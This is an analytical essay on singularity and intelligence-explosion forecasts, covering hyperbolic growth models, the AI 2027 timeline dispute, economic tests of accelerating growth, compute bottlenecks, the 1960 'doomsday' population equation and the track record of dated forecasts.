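Yudkowsky's schedule becomes hard to meet long before computers reach any limit set by physics. The tenth doubling would take a day and a half, and the 27th less than a second. In that time, the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers, and then do it again in half the time. Manufacturing and installation involve moving matter, which takes time however fast the machines think.

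The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a more general objection in the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay. He wrote that adding a simple "resistive term" to the equation makes any singularity finite, and that such terms always exist. He meant that nothing works perfectly and that glitches or power failures would interrupt the process. Kurzweil rejected literal infinity because matter and energy seem to be finite.

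Benford is right about the mathematics, but how much his objection matters depends on how large the resistance is. Consider

dV/dt = V² − V³/K

in which resistance is slight at first and brings growth to a stop when V reaches K. If V starts at 1 and K is a million, V is about 87,000 on the date when the equation without resistance gives infinity. It levels off near a million almost immediately afterwards. The resistive term has removed the infinity and left nearly everything that people would care about. If K is 3, on the other hand, V can only triple.

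The asymptote can still be useful as an approximation. Kendiukhov follows Johansen and Sornette in using it to date a change of regime. Ord adds that a hyperbola that fits only briefly can still cover an enormous range of ability, because it rises so steeply. But the equations do not predict how far the rise will go, which depends on whatever eventually stops it.

An acceleration can be dangerous without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. Ord thinks this would create many of the risks people associate with an intelligence explosion, such as leaving safety researchers and public institutions too little time to respond.

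### A speed explosion from inside and outside

Even if the asymptote argument worked perfectly, it would establish only an increase in speed. Hutter imagines a society of minds that exist as software in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, they notice no change in their own lives, but the physical world seems to slow down. If computing power becomes infinite at a finite date, they live through an endless future before that date, and the outside world appears to come to a halt. Hutter compares this to the reverse of falling into a black hole, where outside observers see the astronaut slow down.

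People outside would see the simulated society speed up. For a while, they could record events in the simulation and replay them in slow motion, falling further behind, but eventually their equipment could no longer keep up. The society would probably also compress its data to save memory, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that the observers would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

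Hutter also considers minds that speed up while their environment doesn't. They have longer to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they receive less information for each hour of thought. More thinking about the same facts may eventually stop helping. This applies to the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, because a chip designer who thinks a million times as fast still has to wait for test results. If the extra computing instead goes into creating more minds, each one stays as it was. The larger society might invent things faster, but he sees no clear rule that decisions improve with the number of people.

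The danger to people outside depends on how the machines gain computing power. If they turn a fixed amount of matter into better computers, outsiders can watch from a distance. If they turn more and more matter into computers, they compete with people for resources, and Hutter expects people to lose. The first kind of growth must end when the computers are as good as physics allows, and the second when no more matter is within reach.

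### The AI 2027 curve and quantities that can reach infinity

Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything physically impossible happening. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises steadily to perfect play. If skill is instead measured as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same program's score becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord makes the same point about reliability, since a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100%.

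This matters for a dispute about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. One version of its timelines model extrapolated METR's time horizon on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (r = 1.8 in the table above). The doubling times then add up to ten times the first, so if the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

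In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal objected that the forecasters had given too little justification for this curve and that it makes the forecast insensitive to how capable AI is at the start. Starting from a horizon of one hour and a four-month doubling time, the curve reaches 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work, after 31 months. Starting from one second, it takes 37 months. A starting point 3,600 times lower thus delays the date by only six months, whereas with a constant doubling time the delay would be almost four years. The date depends largely on how fast doubling times are assumed to shrink, and the evidence for that rate is much weaker than the evidence that horizons have grown.

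The forecasters' case for some acceleration is stronger than the case for infinite computer speed. A person who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings could be easier. A system that could complete tasks of any length as reliably as people would have no finite horizon, so an infinite value is not absurd here. But neither point is a reason to choose 10% over any other rate.

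According to Ord, an infinite horizon would show only that a system is perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computation. Ord also doubts that longer horizons would by themselves shorten the generation time, because they measure how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

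## Whether faster computing speeds up research and the economy

For decades, engineers have used computers to design better computers. If faster computing speeds up research as much as the asymptote argument requires, some acceleration might already be visible in the history of technology and the economy.

### More productive engineers and harder problems

Hanson saw no such acceleration. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, he said many people picture an intelligence explosion as an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, with each step only as hard as the last.

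Hanson objected that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so further schooling eventually adds less, and factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up because, he argued, their design tasks had become harder.

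He also argued that faster calculation raises the level of economic output, not its growth rate. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and cheaper calculation makes it 10% larger. It is then about three years ahead of its old path, but it still grows by 3% a year. A steady series of such gains would add a constant amount to the growth rate, but the rate would not keep rising.

On the mailing list, Hanson pointed out that computers had become enormously faster over the past century, but progress had not sped up much. According to Finney and colleagues, the software developer Hal Finney replied that there might still be too little computing power to make a difference. He suggested comparing the world's total computing power with its total brainpower. If computing power kept growing, it would overtake brainpower within a few decades and then become thousands or millions of times greater. He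 thought the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor if programs could solve problems as well as people do.

A simple calculation supports Finney. If computers start with 0.1% of the power of all human brains and double every two years, they add only 3% to the total after ten years. After 20 years they double the total, and after 30 years they multiply it by more than 30. We would therefore expect a century without visible acceleration whether Finney was right or wrong.

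Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy, growth would settle at a doubling about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But the world economy now takes roughly 20 years to double, so this would be a tenfold acceleration, which would transform society within a decade despite being far slower than an intelligence explosion.

### How much harder each doubling has become

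Hanson was right that the design tasks got harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms.

This 18-fold increase in researchers is small per doubling. At one doubling every two years, there were 22 doublings in about 44 years, so the number of researchers grew by a factor of 18^(1/22), or about 1.14, with each doubling. Since every doubling took the same two years, each needed about 14% more research than the one before.

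Machine researchers would double in speed each time, so the asymptote disappears only if each doubling takes at least twice as much research as the last. An increase of 14% is far smaller than that. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next three take about 14, 8 and 4 months, and the asymptote arrives after 4.7 years instead of 4.

Researchers may duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number may not double the rate of progress. This would delay the asymptote but not prevent it. If the speed of progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, each doubling still takes about 75% as long as the last, and the asymptote arrives after about eight years.

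The 18-fold figure includes only the growth in the number of researchers, not their better computers, so it understates how much harder the work became. But better tools would have had to make each researcher about 75% more productive with every doubling to remove the asymptote, or more than 200,000 times as productive over 22 doublings. That is hard to believe, so growing difficulty alone does not refute the asymptote argument.

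The growing difficulty of research is a more immediate problem for forecasters who expect Moore's law to continue until machines can take over the work. If the number of human researchers stopped rising before then, each doubling would take about 14% longer than the last.

### What faster thinking does not speed up

The calculation above assumes that research consists only of thinking. Max More, another participant in the 1998 debate, objected that even a superfast mind would have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people. If waiting takes up a fifth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinkers can finish it only five times as fast. Ord adds that Moore's law has required growing amounts of capital as well as labour.

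Most experiments in AI research run on computers, but computing power is limited. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If AI systems make ideas easy to generate, the supply of chips for testing those ideas may determine how fast research advances.

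How much this matters depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. They propose randomly varying how much staff and computing research teams receive. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

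Better algorithms may also need bigger machines. One study of language models found that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until developers get more computing. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large machines simply because they were building large machines. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work without extra computing.

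AI may also improve some parts of the work and not others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total cost falls by only about half, so overall efficiency almost doubles and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect the biggest gains where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

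Money can relieve some of these shortages. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model. But building takes time and requires permission, and developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. In 1998, Finney worried that laboratories would produce ideas faster than society could adopt them. Hanson replied that this had always been the case, and that the rate at which people can absorb change had long limited growth.

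### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

Nordhaus asked what economic data should look like if computing were about to cause explosive growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year (Nordhaus, 2017). He had circulated a first draft in 2015 and later published the work as a journal article (Nordhaus, 2021).

His central question is how easily computing can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. As computing gets cheaper, firms spend a larger share of their budget on it if the elasticity is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1. In the second case, the inputs that computing cannot replace limit economic growth.

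In Nordhaus's model, output Y depends on labour L and on information capital K, meaning computers, software and the like:

Y = F(AK, L)

K′ = sY − δK

Here A is the productivity of information capital, which grows at a constant rate h. People save a fraction s of output and invest it in new capital, and a fraction δ of the old capital wears out each year. If the elasticity stays above 1, labour gradually becomes unimportant and Y approaches cAK, where c is a constant. The growth rate of output is then

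h + scA − δ

A grows exponentially, so the scA term does too, and the growth rate has no upper limit. Output follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 in which A grows by 10% a year. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Capital eventually receives nearly all income, but wages are still growing by 200% a year by year 80 because output grows faster than labor's share of it shrinks.

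He then looked for signs of this process in American data, most of which ended in 2014 or 2015.

| What Nordhaus tested | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | It is close to 1, and the data cannot show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
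| Is capital's share of income rising? | It has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Is capital growing faster and faster relative to output? | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Do faulty statistics hide rapid productivity growth? | Industries that use information technology show no broad surge | Negative |

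Even the two positive results put the singularity far away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the recent rate of increase, this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. The rise in capital's share may also have other causes, such as housing.

Cheap computing could also speed up growth if consumers spent a growing share of their money on it, so Nordhaus tested demand separately. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest slightly lost share, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1% a year. Information technology gained share as it got cheaper, but he found no consistent evidence that demand for it was elastic.

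The tests are good evidence that computing was not about to transform the American economy in 2015. They are weaker evidence about what AI might do later, because the acceleration in Nordhaus's simulation becomes obvious only after decades. His model also leaves out the feedback Good and Yudkowsky had in mind, since it assumes that information capital improves by 10% a year no matter how much research computers do. Nordhaus mentions models in which research builds on its own results and growth becomes unlimited, but says economists had not taken that prospect seriously because productivity had not accelerated and the models ignored diminishing returns.

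In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson praised the 2015 draft for setting a good standard but noted that it was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity. He asked readers for a simple model that fitted the data better.

The economy still showed little sign of accelerating in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

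### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson did expect growth to accelerate, but for a different reason. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he divided history into periods of roughly steady exponential growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years after they began farming, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up about 250 times with farming and about a further 60 times with industry.

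A third shift of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought that machines able to do most human work could cause this shift, because factories can build machines much faster than people can raise and train workers. Growth would jump to a new steady rate, so this account has no asymptote and does not require doubling times to keep shrinking.

The account fits Hanson's first objection to Vinge, that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years even though human brains did not get faster. It also explains how growth could be steady for two centuries and then change within a few years. But two shifts are a small sample, and both happened long before computers. They make another shift more believable but don't show when it will come or how large it will be. To predict a date, a forecaster still needs to know when machines will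 be able to replace most workers.

### Measurements from AI research in 2026

By 2026, economists could test for the feedback within AI research, where it should appear well before it affects the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress accelerates even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stay fixed. This acceleration could be temporary, so it wouldn't necessarily lead to an asymptote.

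They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has about tripled each year, while research effort, including computing for experiments, has also about tripled. Over the long run, 1% more effort therefore brings about 1% more efficiency.
2. The index rises by about 6.5 points when the computing used for training grows by a factor of 2.7. Better algorithms should have the same effect as more computing, so one point takes roughly 15% more efficiency.
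3. Progress can therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If they gained nothing from AI in early 2025, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point. To reach the 15% threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

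Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported 1.4-fold to twofold gains, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But all these figures are averages over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One recent estimate put the improvement in algorithms at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and Anthropic's self-reported gain would exceed it. But effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists called the calculation "very loose" in a note (METR, 2026) and said they could not rule out a long and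 rapid acceleration.

AI companies have published more direct measurements, but outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that AI was already speeding up the company's work but could not yet build its own successor without people. Lines of code added per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. When Anthropic compared decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, more code does not mean proportionally more progress, and good decisions still need experiments to test them.

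Handing part of the research to AI also speeds up the whole less than one might expect. If AI did a quarter of the work without taking up any of the researchers' time, and they spent the time saved on the rest, the research would go only a third faster. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace this way.

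## What a fitted growth curve can and cannot show

Direct measurements of AI speeding up AI research cover only a year or two, so forecasters still rely mostly on extrapolating longer trends. They usually defend this by pointing out how well a curve has fitted the data so far. That is weak support if other curves would have fitted the data just as well but lead to very different forecasts.

### Levelling off looks exponential at first

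Suppose a quantity X follows a logistic curve with a ceiling K. Its percentage growth rate is

r · (1 − X/K)

where r is the rate at which it would grow without a ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, it grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential. If it originally doubled every two years, the midpoint of the curve, where X reaches half its ceiling, is ln(99)/r, or about 13 years, away.

| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Shortfall below the exponential | Years until the midpoint |
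|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.002 years | 0.1% | 20 |
| 1% | 2.02 years | 1% | 13 |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 2.7 years | 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 4 years | 50% | 0 |

Nobody could detect a 10% shortfall from exponential growth in data on computing, because estimates of what a machine cost have errors much larger than 10%. Yet ten years after the growth curve's midpoint, a forecast that extended the exponential would be 33 times too high.

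Faster growth is just as hard to rule out from the data. Moravec's equation for computers that help to design their successors is the logistic equation with one sign changed (V + V² instead of V − V²), and it too deviates from the exponential by only 1% about 13 years before its vertical asymptote. A long record of steady doubling is therefore compatible with later levelling off, continued exponential growth or a vertical asymptote.

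Forecasters can sometimes use facts from outside the data to identify a limit on growth. Coffman and Odlyzko, for example, knew that the number of Internet users could not exceed the number of people. Forecasters have no comparable figure for how much computing 1,000 dollars can eventually buy. If Kurzweil is right that one S-curve follows another, that amount depends on technologies that nobody has invented yet.

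### The doomsday equation

A famous forecast of world population shows how long a curve can fit before it fails. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, started from the usual view that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off along a logistic curve. But people can communicate and form coalitions, the three argued, until the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then grow faster. They assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with a power of the population N, which gives

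N = K/τ^k

where τ is the number of years left before N becomes infinite, and K and k are constants to estimate from data.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fits the curve N = K/(t₀ − t)ᵏ to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, where N is the population in year t and t₀ is the date at which the curve becomes infinite. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. It typically deviated from the data by only about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains before t₀, as in Yudkowsky's scenario for computers.

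The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. That date matches the decimal in the fitted year, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and a margin of error of 5.5 years is too wide to justify naming a day.

Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same equation: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. For fun, they ran the curve backwards too, which gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The equation fitted two thousand years of data very well but gave absurd results outside that range.

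Sources disagree about how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant the forecast. The paper's subtitle makes it conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat" that would halve the birth rate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and calls it tongue-in-cheek. He thinks its real lesson was that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt. However, SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that when mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper, its authors firmly defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. Textbooks kept citing the equation, usually at face value, into the 1980s.

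### Why the equation worked for so long

Citing the hyperbola was reasonable until the 1980s. Official projections kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and the hyperbola predicted it more accurately. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

The table compares the dates on which the fitted curve passes various levels with what happened.

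| World population | Year on the 1960 curve | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1980 | about 1975 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 |
| 12 billion | 2011 | not expected this century |

Accounts differ about when the forecast failed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says the close fit ended in the late 1970s, and SciTechDaily says population fell behind the curve around 1993. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The last two accounts nearly agree, because the curve gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, very close to the actual population.

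Comparing growth rates reveals the problem more than a decade before comparing totals does. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. The curve required only 1.6% that year, so the population was growing faster than the curve. But the curve required 2.1% by 1980 and 3% by 1994, while actual growth was slowing. The lead from the fast years hid the slowdown in the totals until the early 1990s.

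The equation had a plausible mechanism. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes the feedback as more people producing more technology, which supports more people. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that a feedback of this kind could help explain population growth over the past million years. The feedback broke down because better technology no longer led people to have more children. Contraception became easier to get, more women had education and jobs, and families moved to cities. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had recommended.

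In October 2026, *Science* published an essay on the forecast by the economist Javier Birchenall. As Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports, he considers the mathematics sound and thinks the mistake was to treat the demographic conditions of one period as permanent. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He closes with a mock forecast of his own, in which the whole world shrinks by 0.77% a year, as Japan does, and is empty by 5 May 3108. (At a constant 0.77%, about two million people would still be alive then.)

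The evidence for the feedback has also weakened. TechSpot notes that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 makes the link between population size and growth rate less clear. These recent figures cover a tiny part of history, but they strongly affect the result because they include the largest populations. Researchers derive the oldest figures partly from assumptions about technology and land use, so a curve that fits them may partly reflect those assumptions.

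The stated margin of 5.5 years was also far too small, because it allowed for scatter in the data but not for error in the equation itself. Even the same equation can fit the population record with a different date. *End of the world in 2026?* provides an interactive version and suggests that an asymptote around 2100, with k = 1.17, fits reasonably well by eye.

### What population growth implies for computing

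*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the world had about 8.3 billion people a month before that date. The 1960 forecast assumed that the conditions behind recent population growth would last. TechSpot warns of the same risk in forecasts of runaway AI progress, which make a similar assumption about recent growth. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because population growth slowed without reaching a physical limit, while there was still enough food and room. Kurzweil's argument that physics allows vastly more computing is therefore not enough to show that growth in computing will continue.

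But the slowdown in population growth is not evidence that computing must slow down in the same way. Families chose to have fewer children as they got richer, whereas companies that profit from computers have so far bought more of them. If the feedback in computing stops, the cause will probably be a different one, such as harder research, limited budgets or a shortage of electricity.

Slowing growth counts much more heavily against a forecast of an asymptote than against a forecast that a threshold will be reached. The fitted population curve was only three years off for six billion people, even though growth had already been slowing for decades. Similarly, a forecaster who needs computers to reach a certain level can be nearly right with the wrong curve if they reach it before the real trend falls far below the curve. The population curve's forecast of 12 billion was hopeless, because the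 United Nations' projected peak is only 10.3 billion, according to the IBTimes UK article.

### Counting milestones since the Big Bang

Kurzweil's case for acceleration before computers relies partly on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events such as the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion (when most main groups of animals appeared), agriculture, printing and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

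Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, a paper first circulated in 2024, fitted curves to two lists of this kind. If t is the calendar year, the number of milestones per year is

2.054/(2029 − t) for one list

1.886/(2027 − t) for the other

Both curves are hyperbolas with an asymptote in the late 2020s. They imply between four and five milestones for every tenfold reduction in the time left before the asymptote.

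Critics suspect this pattern comes from how people write history. We know much more about recent events and divide them more finely. Kurzweil's chart counts the computer and the personal computer as separate milestones, but the Cambrian explosion, which lasted millions of years, as one. If historians name about as many events in the last hundred years as in the previous nine hundred, and as many in the last thousand as in the previous nine thousand, the chart will show a straight line even if the pace of change never varied. The asymptote will also lie close to the date they made the list.

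Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book by plotting 15 lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They showed much the same trend. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but not to the charge of overcounting. The people who made the lists all lived at about the same time and would tend to share the same bias, so combining their lists reduces individual quirks but not that bias.

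The physicist Theodore Modis had collected many of these lists and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from them. In 2002, he assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a milestone that is soon followed by another must have added a lot of complexity. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the resulting complexity values. Milestones keep coming faster on the exponential curve, but Modis preferred the logistic because natural growth usually slows down. On that curve, the pace of change had already peaked, and later milestones would be further apart.

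Modis's objection to the exponential is sound, but his own curve is no more reliable. Its bend depends mostly on the last few milestones, whose importance is the hardest to judge, and he measures complexity using the same gaps between events that overcounting would distort.

The hyperbolas of Bellina and colleagues are easier to test. Taken literally, the one that ends in 2029 implies that four or five new milestones occurred between 2000 and 2026, each comparable to the Cambrian explosion or the beginning of democracy, and that one now occurs every 18 months. Language models might qualify as one, but it is hard to name four others.

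Bellina and colleagues warn against using their fitted values for long-term prediction. In their model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, so each milestone makes the next come faster, by 67% on one list and 84% on the other. The smooth version of the equation has an asymptote, but the version that advances in fixed steps doesn't, for the same reason Ord gives for machines that improve in generations of fixed length. They also criticise earlier work for treating population growth and the pace of milestones as a single process. In their model, population growth depends on interactions between pairs of people, while milestones can come from combinations of any size. Their data on US patents show a different pattern, with very rapid growth until about 1860 and exponential growth after that.

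### The steep part of an exponential is always near

An exponential curve has no "knee" where slow growth becomes fast, although people often talk about one. If a quantity doubles every two years, a chart of any 20-year period has the same shape once the vertical axis is scaled to fit the data. Growth in the first ten years takes up about 3% of the height, and growth in the last four takes up three-quarters. A chart that ends in 1990 seems about to shoot upwards, and so does one that ends in 2020, where everything before 1990 looks flat.

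Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog *The Technium*, concluded from this in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a singularity is an illusion that moves along with the observer. Someone who drew such a chart in 1800 would have thought a singularity was about to happen. Kelly also discusses the blogger Kevin Drum's extension of Kurzweil's milestone chart. The original stopped about 30 years before the present, and Drum's continuation suggested that the singularity was already happening.

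Kelly is right that the steepness of an exponential can't be used to date the singularity, but he goes too far when he calls the singularity meaningless. A steadily growing quantity passes a given level, such as Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, only once, no matter how anyone draws the chart. Extending the chart to a later date doesn't move the asymptote of a hyperbola either.

Kelly also argues, without relying on charts, that people can recognise a transition like the invention of language only afterwards, so life during a singularity would seem continuous. That may be true, but a forecast can be correct about a change that nobody notices at the time.

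### Trends treated as laws

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are more about how people think history works than about the technology. They distinguish a "strong" position, that the transformation is inevitable, from a "weak" one, that it is probable if certain conditions hold. Bostrom takes the weak position, requiring both that current trends continue and that superintelligence is possible. Kurzweil takes the strong position. He extends his law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and calls the singularity humanity's "destiny".

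The historian Henry Adams used the same kind of reasoning before there were computers. According to Fisher and Severini, in 1904 he started from the rate at which coal production doubled and proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Adams's date is close to the 2026 date from the doomsday equation and the 2027 and 2029 dates from the milestone lists. All of these series include the sudden acceleration that came with industry, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A hyperbola fitted to thousands of slow years followed by two very fast centuries tends to have its asymptote soon after the fast ones.

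Calling a trend a law hides the conditions it depends on, such as the growing budgets and research staffs behind Moore's law. People also choose which trends to promote. In the 1998 debate, Chislenko remarked that people watch most closely whatever is about to peak. This makes sense, because a quantity attracts attention after it has grown unusually fast for a while. Clock speeds, for example, were a popular measure of progress until shortly before they stalled.

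Fisher and Severini are right that no amount of technical knowledge can prove that a trend will last. But researchers have studied empirically how often trends of this kind have lasted.

### How well technology trends have predicted

In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and a colleague tested forecasts for 62 technologies. Using only data up to a given past year, they forecast later costs with each of six formulas and compared the forecasts with actual costs. The most accurate formula was Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as accurate. The researchers concluded that technological progress can be forecast, although errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead.

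Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly the errors grow in a 2016 study of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady trend plus random shocks. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has a typical error of

σ · √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of one year's shock. The τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m from error in the estimated trend. Error in the trend becomes the larger part once a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back.

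This supports Vinge and Moravec more than one might expect. Suppose a forecaster has 40 years of data, computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and σ is 0.3, or about 30% a year. A 30-year forecast is then typically off by a factor of nine, but this shifts the date of reaching a threshold by only about six years. In Farmer and Lafond's full model, the effects of shocks carry over into the next year, which makes errors larger, but long forecasts can still be useful.

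All of this assumes that the underlying trend stays the same. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, extending the 2000–2005 trend for ordinary processors to 2022 would have given a forecast that was too optimistic by a factor of more than 100, because progress slowed far more than earlier shocks would have suggested. Studies of this kind may also make technology look more predictable than it is, since researchers can find long records mainly for technologies that succeeded.

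Moore's law and Wright's law are another case of different explanations fitting the same data almost equally well. Production of most of the technologies grew exponentially, and as long as it does, both laws predict the same steady fall in cost. Their predictions diverge when production levels off. If cumulative production has doubled every two years and annual output then stays constant, the next doubling takes 2.9 years, followed by 5.8 and 11.5. Costs would then keep falling at the old rate under Moore's law but much more slowly under Wright's law. If Wright's law holds and spending on AI chips stopped growing, improvements in computing power per dollar could also slow.

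## How the dated forecasts have fared

Some forecasts of the singularity, or of machines that match or exceed human intelligence, have now passed their dates. The table lists those first.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Basis | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, from 1904 | Progress resembles a straight line to infinity | 2025 at the latest | Growth of coal production, extended to human thought | Failed |
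| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | By 2000 | His own judgement | Failed |
| Moravec, 1974 and 1978 | Computers match the brain | About 1984 and 1988 | A crash programme to build much larger machines | Failed; nobody paid for the programme |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Hardware trend | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-like machines at about $1,000 | 2020s | Retina estimate and hardware trend | Open |
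| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Price-performance and brain research | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Brain estimates and hardware trend | Open |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Infinity point, if machines can think by then | About 2036 | Feedback between researchers and the price of computing | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Price-performance | Open |

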